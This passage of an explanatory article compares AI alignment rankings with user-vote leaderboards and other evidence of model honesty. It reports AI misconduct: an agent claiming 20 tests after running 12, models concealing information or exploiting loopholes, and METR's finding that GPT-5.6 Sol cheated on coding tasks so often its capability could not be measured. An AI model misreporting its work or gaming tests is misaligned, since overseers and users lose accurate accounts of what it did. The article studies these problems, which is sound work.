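A confirmed flag still doesn't show why the agent misbehaved. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, separates ordinary errors, such as giving false information by accident, from a model concealing information or exploiting a loophole to reach a goal. An agent that reports 20 tests after running 12 may have miscounted, or training may have taught it that reports of success earn rewards. The manager needs to know about the missing tests in either case, but a developer needs to know the cause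 to fix the problem.

### The index and the votes compared

Arena named GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest-scoring models on its Alignment Index. IT之家 reported that several OpenAI models were near the top, Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and a Claude Fable model was ninth.

The text vote for the following week, October 12–18, had a different order. *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (杨, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon was first with 1525 points, Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 1507, and Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.6 tied for third with 1504. Opus 5.5 therefore did better in the vote than in the index, although the text ranking covers hundreds more models. OpenAI had no model in the text ranking's top ten in either early September or late November.

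OpenAI's models did better on both alignment and factual accuracy than their popularity with voters would suggest. Voters may overlook honesty, but the difference may also arise because the rankings cover different work. One comes from conversations and the other from agents carrying out tasks, and a model may be more careful in one than in the other. The models may also have run with different settings.

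Other tests can give a less favorable picture of the same developer. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports on an evaluation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. On more than 100 coding tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke rules or exploited loopholes more than any other public model METR had evaluated. The model cheated so often that METR couldn't determine how capable it was.

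This doesn't contradict Arena's result, because GPT-6.1 Sol is a different model and Arena found that alignment was improving across generations. METR's tasks may also offer more opportunities to gain by cheating than everyday requests do. A good score on ordinary sessions is limited evidence of how a model will behave when breaking a rule would help it succeed.

Developers therefore need several kinds of evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behavior. It explains where each falls short. Users' preferences aren't one of the three methods.

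Arena could test whether users' approval reflects alignment, because its agent rankings already record praise and complaints. It could compare sessions in which an agent falsely claimed to have finished a task with sessions in which an agent admitted leaving part of the same kind of task undone. If users praised the false claims more often, they would be rewarding deception. If they usually complained about them, their reactions would be useful evidence of honesty, at least when they could discover the truth before the session ended.
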